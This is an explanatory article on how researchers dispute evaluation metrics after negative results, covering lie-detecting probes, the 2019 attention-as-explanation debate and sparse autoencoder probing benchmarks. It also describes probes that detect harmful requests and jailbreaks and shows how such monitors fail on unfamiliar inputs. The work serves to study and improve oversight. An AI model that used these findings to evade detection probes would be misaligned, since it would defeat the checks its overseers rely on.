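# Disputing the evaluation metric after a negative result in interpretability and AI debate

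## What it means to dispute a metric after a negative result

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Interpretability researchers study what neural networks compute internally, looking for signs, for example, that a language model is asserting something it represents as false. Others work on oversight procedures such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Many of these checking methods are experimental. To find out whether one works, researchers run an experiment and score the method with a metric, such as the share of questions answered correctly.

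When a method scores badly, its defenders may give it up, or they may dispute the metric and argue that the experiment measured the wrong thing. That argument is sometimes correct, but anyone can make it after any result. Critics who suspect an evasion call it moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard of success after a failure to avoid the consequences. An honest correction and an evasion can look alike at first, since both follow a bad result and end with a new metric. Telling them apart requires examining how a score bears on a claim.

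### From claim to score

Every evaluation involves a target claim, a property of interest, a metric and a result. The target claim is the statement about a method that the experiment should test, such as "this detector finds lies". The property is what the claim concerns, here the ability to tell lies from honest answers. The metric expresses that property as a quantity, for instance the share of 1,000 labelled answers that the detector sorts correctly, and the result is the value obtained. A researcher uses the claim to predict the result (if the detector finds lies, it should sort most answers correctly), then uses the actual result to assess the claim.

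Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe benchmarks for language models in nearly the same terms, with a task and a metric standing in for a phenomenon and the score supporting a claim about it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence for the claim. With 29 expert reviewers, the team examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. That count was lenient, since it included articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Someone who complains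 that a benchmark does not measure what its name implies will therefore often have a point, whether the scores were good or bad.

Part of the trouble is that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose background concept to a measuring instrument without first writing down exactly what the concept covers, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. If nobody has defined what counts as a "lie" or an "explanation", two parties can look at the same score and disagree in good faith about whether it matters.

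Suppose the lie detector sorts 55% of answers correctly on a test where half the answers are lies, so that guessing would give 50%. The obvious explanation is that the method failed and the detector does not find lies. Another is that the metric is a poor measure of the property, perhaps because the people who labelled the test set marked honest mistakes as lies. A third is that the metric is sound but the assumed link between it and the claim is false. If the claim was that the detector reads the internal signal a model uses when it decides to lie, a low score need not refute it, because another signal that the model ignores might sort the answers better. Only further evidence can distinguish these explanations. A good score is open to the same doubts, although a method's defenders have less reason to raise them.

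How much room there is to dispute a metric depends on the kind of claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes criteria, which can be observed directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, from constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, which cannot. A claim about a criterion leaves little room to dispute the metric, but a claim about a construct needs a proxy metric, one that stands in for a property researchers cannot measure directly. The wider the gap between the proxy and the property, the more evidence is needed to infer one from the other.

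### A detector for a rare behaviour

An objection to the metric succeeds in the following invented example. A company wants to find transcripts in which its AI system behaves in a forbidden way, which happens in 1 case in 100. It has 10,000 labelled transcripts, 100 of which show the behaviour, and it scores detectors by accuracy, the share of transcripts they classify correctly.

| Detector | Cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
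|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| Fires selectively | 80 | 198 | 97.82% |
| Always fires | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |

The engineer who built the selective detector gets a negative result when her system scores lower on accuracy than one that does nothing. She replies that accuracy is the wrong metric, and she is right, because the behaviour is rare and nearly all of the accuracy score comes from transcripts that don't contain it. Anyone could have worked this out before running a detector, and it applies to her rivals' systems as much as to her own. She also hasn't changed her claim. She said that the detector finds the behaviour, and the share of cases caught measures that more directly than accuracy does.

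However, she must also report false alarms, because a detector that always fires would score highest on the share of cases caught. Only 80 of her 278 alarms are genuine. A change of metric is easier to trust when it still exposes the method to unfavorable results like this.

Another engineer builds a detector that catches 12 of the 100 cases with 99 false alarms. A plain keyword search catches 40 with the same number of false alarms. He answers that the share of cases caught misses the point, because the analysts who use his detector like its clear reports and feel they understand the system better. He has not found a flaw in the metric. It measured what he claimed, and his detector still misses 88 of the 100 cases. He has replaced the property of interest with another on which his detector happens to do well.

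The engineer might say that analysts would hardly like a useless tool, but there is some evidence against relying on their opinion. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave 32 trained undergraduates explanations of a model's decisions from five methods, asked them to rate the explanations, and collected over 2,100 of their predictions of what the model would do on further inputs. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped students foresee the model's response to an altered input. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions. This was a small study of students and older explanation methods, so it does not show that users' opinions never carry information, but it is enough to leave the engineer with the burden of showing that his tool is useful. He could test this by measuring whether analysts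 find more cases with his detector than without it, though the result could go against him.

### Other replies to a bad result

Disputing the metric is one of several ways to answer a negative result, and it is easily confused with the others. A defender who disputes the metric keeps the original claim and denies that the result counts against it. Alternatively, a defender can accept the result but claim that the method is useful for something else, narrow the original claim to what the evidence supports, or accept the result for the tested version and predict that a later version will do better.

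All of these responses can be reasonable, but they affect the original claim differently. Salaudeen and colleagues give an example of narrowing: if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is decent evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached human-expert-level reasoning. Someone who retreats to the linear algebra claim gives up the claim about expert-level reasoning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose a new use in *Position*, which discusses sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts from a language model's internal activity. They grant that simple alternatives have beaten the tool at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance, but argue that its strength lies in discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. On this account, the old results stand and the new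 claim needs its own evidence. Defenders cause confusion when they present a new use as if it refuted the old result. A promised improvement is not evidence until someone builds it, and even then it takes a sound metric to recognise it.

### What researchers measure inside a language model

Most of the disputes in interpretability concern a few shared techniques. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every fragment of the text. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.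 It distinguishes a weak version of the assumption, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all do. Several lines of evidence support the weak version, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

The simplest way to look for such a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations. For example, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the activation vector x for each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The vector w is then the candidate direction for truth. A probe can be dense, using every dimension of x, or sparse, using only a few. A known weakness, which Sharkey and colleagues stress, is that a probe can find information about a concept in the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

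Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The positive example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are. The detector that never fires, which had 99% accuracy, gets an AUROC of 0.5 if it gives every transcript the same score. But when the behaviour is rare enough, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

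An AUROC of 0.85 means little on its own, so researchers compare it with a baseline, a simpler or rival method scored on the same task. In interpretability, a negative result is often a respectable score that a baseline matches. Researchers also test out-of-distribution, on data that differ systematically from the training data. If the false statements in the training set were all longer than the true ones, a probe could do well there by responding to length, and testing it on data without that difference would reveal the problem. In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations as it runs and observe how its output changes. For example, they might copy activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

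A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already named and labelled. One might hope to read the remaining concepts off the model's individual neurons, but a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to untangle them. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. An encoder converts the activation vector x into a vector z, usually longer than x, and a decoder turns z back into an approximate copy, x̂. Each entry of z is a latent, one unit of the autoencoder, which researchers hope will stand for one concept. Peng and colleagues give a standard form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

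L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the autoencoder's copy of them. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most latents to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active but usually makes the copy worse. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents. Sparsity makes sense because a large body of text may involve a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence involves few. After training, researchers read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to name what they have in common. Early work on a small model found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

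The loss contains no term that rewards latents for matching concepts. An autoencoder with a separate latent for every data point could reconstruct its training data perfectly with one latent active at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this would make the dictionary less interpretable. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. A latent that seems to mark words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because another latent already covers that word. The sparsity penalty rewards this because one fewer latent is active, but the first latent then no longer matches its label.

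The direct remedy would be to compare the latents with a list of the concepts the model really uses, but nobody has such a list. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, says this is why the field depends on proxy metrics. The usual ones, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), are reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its own activations. Later benchmarks added tests closer to practical use, such as training a probe on a handful of latents, but these have problems too. Chanin audited six metrics from the standard benchmark suite and judged two of them unfit for evaluating autoencoders. He also notes that a metric can return nearly the same score on every run and still measure the wrong thing. So when a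 defender of sparse autoencoders objects to a metric, the objection has some initial plausibility, and a critic can't settle the matter without a list of the model's real concepts.

Similar arguments have followed negative results elsewhere. In 2019 researchers disagreed over which experiment could show that attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each word of its input, explain a prediction. Researchers also disagree over whether losing to simple probes matters for sparse autoencoders, which have other purposes. In work on truth probes, a direction can be judged by how well it classifies statements or by how much the model's output changes when someone intervenes on it. In AI debate, some researchers measure the judge's accuracy, and others measure the incentive that debate gives an AI to argue for the true answer. In each case, the questions are which step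 in the inference failed and whether the objection to the old metric would have been just as good if the method had passed.

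## Attention weights as explanations: the 2019 dispute over the test

The argument over attention weights began in 2019, and enough work has followed for its outcome to be fairly clear. It concerned text classifiers much smaller than today's language models. Most of them used an encoder known as a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector h_t for each word t. An attention mechanism scores each vector and converts the scores into weights α_t, which are never negative and add up to 1. The model then forms the weighted sum

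h_α = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

and computes its prediction from h_α alone. Suppose the task is to tell good film reviews from bad ones, and the vector at the word "waste" gets a weight of 0.6 in a review that the model classes as negative. It is tempting to conclude that the model did so because of "waste". The weights cost nothing extra to compute, there is one for each word, and researchers can print them as a heatmap over the text. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recall that early work on machine translation plotted the weights and found that they often linked words that translate each other.

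### Two predictions that mostly failed

Many papers took attention weights to show why a model made its prediction, but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, knew of no formal test of this claim. They reasoned that if it were true, the weights should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They checked both on ten datasets. Seven involved sorting texts into two classes (film reviews, news stories, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries), two involved answering questions, and one involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

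They compared attention weights with gradients, which give the change in the prediction when a word's input changes very slightly, and leave-one-out scores, which give the change when the word is removed. To compare how these measures ranked the words, they used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With LSTM encoders, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. For film reviews it was about 0.4, which means the two rankings agreed on roughly 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The averages for leave-one-out scores were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

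Kendall's τ is a weak measure for long texts, which contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher than attention's agreement by more than 0.2 on average. When they tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement. Because it reads the whole text, the vector at "waste" may carry information from every other word, so a large weight on that vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

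To test the other prediction, they first shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and found that the output often barely changed. Then they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same output. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from discharge summaries, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving the weight off them did change the output.

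Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar conclusion without searching for alternative weights. They set a trained classifier's attention weights to zero one by one, starting with the largest, until the classifier's decision changed. If large weights mark what matters, a few removals should be enough. Ranking the weights by gradients instead changed the decision with fewer removals in more than half of the test texts for 10 of the 16 models with an encoder. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, though, and in models without an encoder it did about as well as ranking by gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

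### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing, but argued that the search for alternative weights had too much freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output fixed, and it could do this separately for each text. The search also set the weights directly, whereas a trained attention mechanism computes them from the text. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights, nor had they measured how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs.

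Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people who use attention this way offer it as "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of another set of weights does not make the original set false. Jain and Wallace had already listed both this objection and the one about detached weights among their paper's limitations, but had drawn a stronger conclusion than their critics thought the evidence allowed.

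Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the two-class datasets, with the same LSTM design. The simplest replaced the trained weights with equal ones to see whether the model needed attention. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right (1 is perfect). Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news stories and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. They dropped the last two datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This undermines some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, because shuffling weights that do nothing doesn't change the prediction. But it doesn't support attention as an explanation either, since nobody could use the weights to explain those models.

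They also trained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a good deal between runs, which made the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights hardly varied, so chance could not explain the differences.

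The most important test was a fairer adversary. Instead of adjusting the weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model, a, to imitate the predictions of the original model, b, while computing different attention weights. For each text the training minimised

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the distance between the two models' predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. If attention were hard to manipulate, the predictions would get worse as soon as the weights moved away. Mostly they did not. On all four remaining datasets the team found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and an F1 on a par with the original model's. On full-length film reviews they could raise the divergence to 0.691, practically the maximum, and F1 fell only from about 0.90 to 0.888. On diabetes,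 where attention mattered more, the same push cut it from about 0.78 to 0.64. They reported that most of the curves supported the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although Jain and Wallace's method had considerably exaggerated the effect.

In the remaining test they took the weights from one model and imposed them on a simpler network that looks at each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do better with them. These were its F1 scores:

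| Source of the imposed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, and the adversary's did badly on all of them except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good alternative and that the attention mechanism learns something in ordinary training about which words matter.

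That conclusion is reasonable, but Jain and Wallace had asked a slightly different question: whether the weights show what the LSTM itself relied on. The simpler network learns from the correct labels and is scored on predicting them, so the test shows whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task. The adversaries still pose a problem for attention as an explanation of the model's decisions, since they classify reviews about as well as the original model while their weights are a poor guide to the informative words. Someone who read an adversary's heatmap as an explanation of its decisions would be misled.

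### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights are explanations depends on what one means by an explanation. A plausible explanation convinces people, and a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In a later article for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they imagine an AI system that forecasts rain on the basis that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation citing cloud formations would be plausible but unfaithful, while one citing the god would be faithful and would tell the designer something they urgently need to know.

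Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had often conflated plausibility with faithfulness, and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it. They also insisted that the two properties need different evidence. Human ratings can establish only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. In their invented case, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with its reasoning.

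Jain and Wallace's search proves little about whether attention weights are plausible explanations, since a prediction can have several convincing ones. But they had said from the start that they were testing faithfulness, so defending attention as plausible addresses a different claim and does not refute their result. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this, holding that work aimed at plausible rationales was still viable but that researchers who wanted the one true, faithful account of a model should hesitate. They did not test human readers, so the claim that attention is plausible still needed evidence.

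Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the disagreement over faithfulness to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied mainly on the idea that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied mainly on the idea that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Neither idea is obviously true. Two students can get the same answers by different methods, so their explanations can differ and both be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it pointless to ask whether a method is faithful, yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

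The reply holds up well as a criticism of the first experiment. The check with equal weights would have been just as damaging if Jain and Wallace had reported good results for attention on the news stories. The complaint about the adversary's freedom would have had less force against a positive result, because a search that free would have been strong evidence for attention if it had found nothing. The complaint is still credible because Wiegreffe and Pinter built a stricter search that could have come out in attention's favor, and published the result when it largely did not. They gave up the claim that attention is a faithful explanation in general, but maintained that trained weights carry some information about which words matter and that researchers should check each model and dataset separately.

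### A better baseline, and later practice

Bastings and Filippova compared attention with saliency methods, such as gradients and the deletion of words. They observed that the goal in most of the papers was to find out which input words mattered for a prediction, and that the intended reader was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. They usually follow the whole computation from the input word to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed the words together. Computing a gradient takes about one line of code. Researchers had even been grading attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used directly instead.

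Saliency methods also have faults. Deleting a word can change a prediction only because the altered text no longer resembles the training data, and some methods have proved unreliable. Bastings and Filippova also allowed that attention might be useful for a different goal or reader, and cited a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, found that the answer also varies with the task. Studies of larger models had found attention heads (separate attention mechanisms running side by side) that track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. These findings help describe a model as a whole, but they don't explain a single decision, which was the question in 2019. Other researchers tried to change attention so that it would provide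 better explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace's critique with prompting several such changes, including training objectives that tie each vector more closely to its own word.

Recent authors still disagree about who won. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the matter contested and notes that most of the early evidence came from classifiers unlike current language models. Talk of a consensus is premature, at least on faithfulness. Some authors who side with the reply now add their own check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply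 to a court case, removes the sentences with the highest attention scores and tests whether the prediction changes.

For language models, the more careful work treats attention weights as a clue that needs confirming. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, the average share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, so the weights did not distinguish failures from successes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states the general rule that weights cannot establish causes without an intervention, and researchers hold truth probes to the same standard. *Attention Degradation* follows this rule by shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

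Researchers still use attention weights to explain model behavior. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions about a user's false beliefs and found that attention to the false claim was higher when the model answered incorrectly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten, even after controlling for the claim's length. The correlation is consistent, but without an intervention it cannot show that the extra attention caused the errors.

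## Sparse autoencoders: from reconstruction error to downstream probing

Critics of sparse autoencoders objected to the metric while scores were good and improving, whereas in the attention dispute the defenders objected to an experiment after their method had done badly. Through 2023 and 2024 researchers released successive designs, and the newer ones generally reconstructed a model's activations more accurately. By early 2025 some of these researchers doubted that this accuracy meant what they had hoped, and they proposed a harder metric.

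### Why reconstruction error came first

Reconstruction error was the obvious first proxy metric for autoencoders because it is already part of the training loss and needs no labelled data. But an autoencoder that could use all its latents at once would copy an activation almost perfectly, so researchers compare autoencoders at the same sparsity. They measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token (a word or a fragment of one). If two autoencoders both average 50 active latents, the one with the smaller error has captured more of the activation.

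To compare errors across models, researchers often report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

E is the average over tokens, and Var(x) is the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0.

The argument for ranking sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error was that one that rebuilds activations well from a few parts has probably found the right parts. The metric doesn't test whether it has. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) objected in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that such metrics are easy to optimise but do not necessarily track the real goal of understanding neural networks better. They argued that autoencoders that serve this goal should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

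Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the same position. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the team's results in March 2025, looked for "a task that can be described without making any reference to interpretability". Detecting harmful requests meets this criterion because anyone can count how many a detector catches without judging its latents. People's ratings of how understandable a latent looks do refer to interpretability, and they could establish only plausibility, as in the attention dispute.

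These critics had worked on the method themselves. The DeepMind team had released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, had also co-written two of the papers that introduced designs with better reconstruction. Because they share these two authors, the studies are not fully independent, but the critics' earlier work on autoencoders makes it unlikely that they picked a metric to make the method look bad.

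Both teams chose probing as their task and expected autoencoders to help. A dense probe may learn accidental patterns when the training data are scarce or misleading. A probe that uses only a few latents, each representing a concept, should be less likely to do so. Researchers call this built-in preference an inductive bias.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from fairly simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether code is in Python, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The team ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

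To build an autoencoder probe, they passed each activation through a Gemma Scope autoencoder and looked for latents that behaved differently in the two classes. The score for latent i was

d_i = | average of z_i over positive examples − average of z_i over negative examples |

They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on only the k latents with the highest scores. They used k = 16 for a probe that was easy to interpret and k = 128 for a stronger one, with autoencoders of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The baselines used the raw activations and were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose among ten settings for each baseline.

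With this many probes, some can easily score well by luck, so a researcher who reports whichever autoencoder probe does best on the test data will tend to overstate how good it is. Kantamneni and Engels nearly did this. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled that autoencoders had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but that the advantage proved unreliable once they chose between methods without looking at the test scores.

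Their final design, which they named the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who must choose a method in advance. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples set aside for this choice) and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with the five baselines alone and again with the autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner gains from having autoencoders available.

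The gain from adding autoencoder probes can be negative. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.88, a practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the autoencoder probe and gets 0.88 instead of 0.89. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that adding several autoencoder probes makes such mistakes more likely, so they also compared the best autoencoder probe directly with the best baseline. Autoencoders still did worse on average.

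In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team was not surprised, since a dense probe can easily find the right direction given plenty of good data. They then tried four harder regimes where they thought a better inductive bias should matter.

| Regime | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for autoencoder probes |
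|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without them | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without them | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One such probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for 8 datasets | One such probe against logistic regression | Often generalised worse |

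In the last two regimes, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it was a poor basis for choosing a probe and the methods had to be compared head to head. With very little data, the procedure often chose autoencoder probes, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of autoencoders. The results for standard conditions, scarce data, imbalance and label noise also held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although autoencoders did better on a few datasets with that model.

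Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the question stays the same. The team translated the test texts for some datasets, and for others they misspelt names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. One task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, automatically labelled as marking mentions of living rooms, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. Across translations in 15 languages, it responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label was reasonable for the texts that produced it, but it was broader than the concept the latent had captured.

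This explains more of the failure than spurious correlations do. The team had a language model rank the latents in three failing probes by relevance to the task, then removed the least relevant ones. Removing them raised AUROC under covariate shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than the drop the shift had caused.

### Early wins that a better baseline removed

The most encouraging results for autoencoders came from inspecting the data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences it flagged were labelled "grammatical" but were plainly wrong, such as "He will can go". The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict, which disagreed with the dataset's label in 25% of cases. However, an ordinary logistic regression also found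 mislabelled sentences.

The same thing happened with a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team later ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion from the probe alone. Autoencoders still had some advantages. Researchers can look up an autoencoder's latents on existing websites, and a single ordinary probe might miss a pattern that is only the second or third most important. On the CoLA sentences whose labels were wrong, the single latent also agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did.

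Pooling gave the clearest example of how much a comparison of probes depends on the baseline. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. The difference could matter a great deal, because the revealing word may come early in a prompt. Anthropic's baseline pooled the raw activations in the same way, but this works poorly because a single dimension of an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value is of little use to a classifier.

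Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 randomly chosen datasets. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. The team then built a baseline that could also use the whole text. It computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = softmax_t(x_t · q)

The probe learns two vectors: q, which determines how much weight each token t receives, and v, the direction the probe detects. Softmax turns the scores x_t · q into weights, as in attention-based text classifiers. When each side could choose between pooled and last-token probes on validation data, the autoencoders' win rate fell to 8.7%.

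That is still four times the original 2.2%, so pooling helps autoencoders on a few tasks. But more than half of the apparent improvement came from comparing a method that read the whole text with baselines that read one token. Kantamneni and colleagues raised the same doubt about a 2025 study that reported a win for autoencoders on safety-related datasets, because its baselines also used a single token. They also tried another of that study's techniques, turning each latent into an on-or-off signal, and it made results worse.

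To check whether newer designs were catching up, they also compared eight architectures, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. Later architectures had achieved lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but their probing performance showed only a slight upward trend, which was much smaller than the variation between datasets and not statistically significant.

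Kantamneni and colleagues described probing as a better proxy than reconstruction error, but still a proxy, and said in the published abstract that they could not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Their evidence is strong against one claim, that replacing activations with latents gives better classifiers for concepts chosen in advance. It covers many kinds of data, and they worked hardest on the conditions they thought would favour autoencoders.

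### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team studied one task in more depth, recognising that a user wants to do something harmful. The label depended on the request, not the model's answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) succeeded.

For training, they combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others innocent, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples from different datasets tested the probes out of distribution. These included two jailbreaks and two innocent transformations that were absent from the training data, such as asking for the text in capital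 letters. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, they put the weaker ones in the training data.

They probed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 out-of-distribution. The best single-latent probes did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same distribution, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe out-of-distribution. The team had predicted the reverse, that sparse probes would be somewhat less accurate on familiar data but more robust on unfamiliar data.

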